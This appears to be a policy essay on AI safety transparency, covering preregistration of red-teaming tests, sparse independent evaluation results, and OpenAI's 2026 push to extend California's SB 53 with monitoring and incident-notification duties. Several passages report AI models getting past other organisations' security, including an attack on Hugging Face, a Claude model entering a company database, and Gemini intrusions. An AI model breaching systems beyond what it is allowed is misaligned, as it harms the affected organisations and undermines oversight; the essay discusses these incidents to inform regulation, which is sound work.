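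Medicine has used advance registration for years. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large US trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but we would expect such a drop if registration made it harder to pick a flattering result.

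Registration works less well when nobody enforces it. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked more than 4,000 clinical trials that US law required to report their results within a year of completion. Only 41% reported on time, and 36% had not reported at all. The public register at least let the researchers count the missing results, which nobody can do for AI red-teaming.

Independent checks are also rare for AI tests in general. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have no second source that might reveal a missing one. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half of the cases. Many of the tests in the collection are unrelated to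 safety, so these figures don't measure how often companies hide bad results.

Reuel and colleagues leave advance plans to separate registration systems, because published documents seldom record such decisions. A register for red-teaming would need to differ somewhat from the medical one. Nobody can predict what an open-ended search for jailbreaks will find, but a company can register who will search, for how many hours, on which model version, and what counts as a serious finding. If OpenAI had registered these details for the four private firms in the Astra card, readers would know how hard the firms had tried and how close to success an attempt had to come before OpenAI counted it as a serious finding.

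Publishing some plans would help attackers or reveal an unreleased product. The company could file those plans privately and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each, a short code calculated from the document. When it later released a plan, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that the company hadn't changed the text.

The paperwork would take little work compared with the testing. The bigger problem is that a company could run a test informally, see that the model did well, and only then register an official test. An outsider couldn't detect this from the register alone, but an embedded evaluator with access to the computing logs could. Companies might also file vague plans, or so many plans that nobody noticed which ones they abandoned. They should therefore have to report a result for every registered plan or explain why there isn't one, even if the reason is that the engineers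 found a bug.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still being trained or tested. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor these models for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger security throughout a model's development. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks 18 days earlier.

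The request was a change for OpenAI, which had opposed the bill that preceded SB 53 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request also concerned a gap in the law, since the attack on Hugging Face triggered none of its disclosure rules.

But a duty to monitor doesn't by itself require a company to tell outsiders what it finds. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, is clearer about disclosure. It calls for a law requiring "prompt written notice to affected parties" if a model under development gets past those parties' security controls without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information.

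That rule would have covered Hugging Face, and probably also the Claude model that got into a company's database during Irregular's tests. Google could have argued that its Gemini intrusions weren't "material", since the model stopped once it identified the targets as real. The rule wouldn't have helped the German wiki's moderator, because anyone could edit the wiki and the agents had no security to get past. The rule also doesn't define "prompt" as a number of days, and only the victim would be notified. Lehane also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, but OpenAI was still working out which ones.

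A broader rule would require companies to notify anyone whose system a model changes or enters without permission. They would have to send the notice, with a copy to the state, within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it happened. OpenAI and others were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September, so companies would need to group repeated events into one notice. They might put a serious break-in into a group of trivial ones, so the state would need the power to ask for the full list.

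OpenAI said its own monitoring and security improvements took "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might be necessary anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Legislators could reduce that problem by limiting the costly duties to large developers, as OpenAI says it wants. They could still require every developer to notify the victim, because notification is cheap.

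Critics also worry that companies will write the rules they have to follow. Lehane acknowledges that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" today. He wants binding federal requirements, but he also wants the laboratories to start developing voluntary standards now. He hopes OpenAI's reporting framework will inform federal policy. If Congress copied that framework, federal law would have no deadline for the slowest investigations.

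Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. At the end of September, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

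Companies need to help draft the technical details because they know what their monitors can record. The important choices for legislators are who gets notified, how soon, and who decides whether an event must be reported. Legislators can test a draft by applying it to the incidents of 2026. If it covers only the Hugging Face incident, the best-known case, it is too narrow.

California's legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI made its request, and none of the four state bills the company endorsed in September would have rewritten SB 53's incident rules. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that settling for a narrower law had been a mistake (*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). On 7 December, Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would add transparency requirements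 for frontier developers and limit some of their computing use. The new session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).
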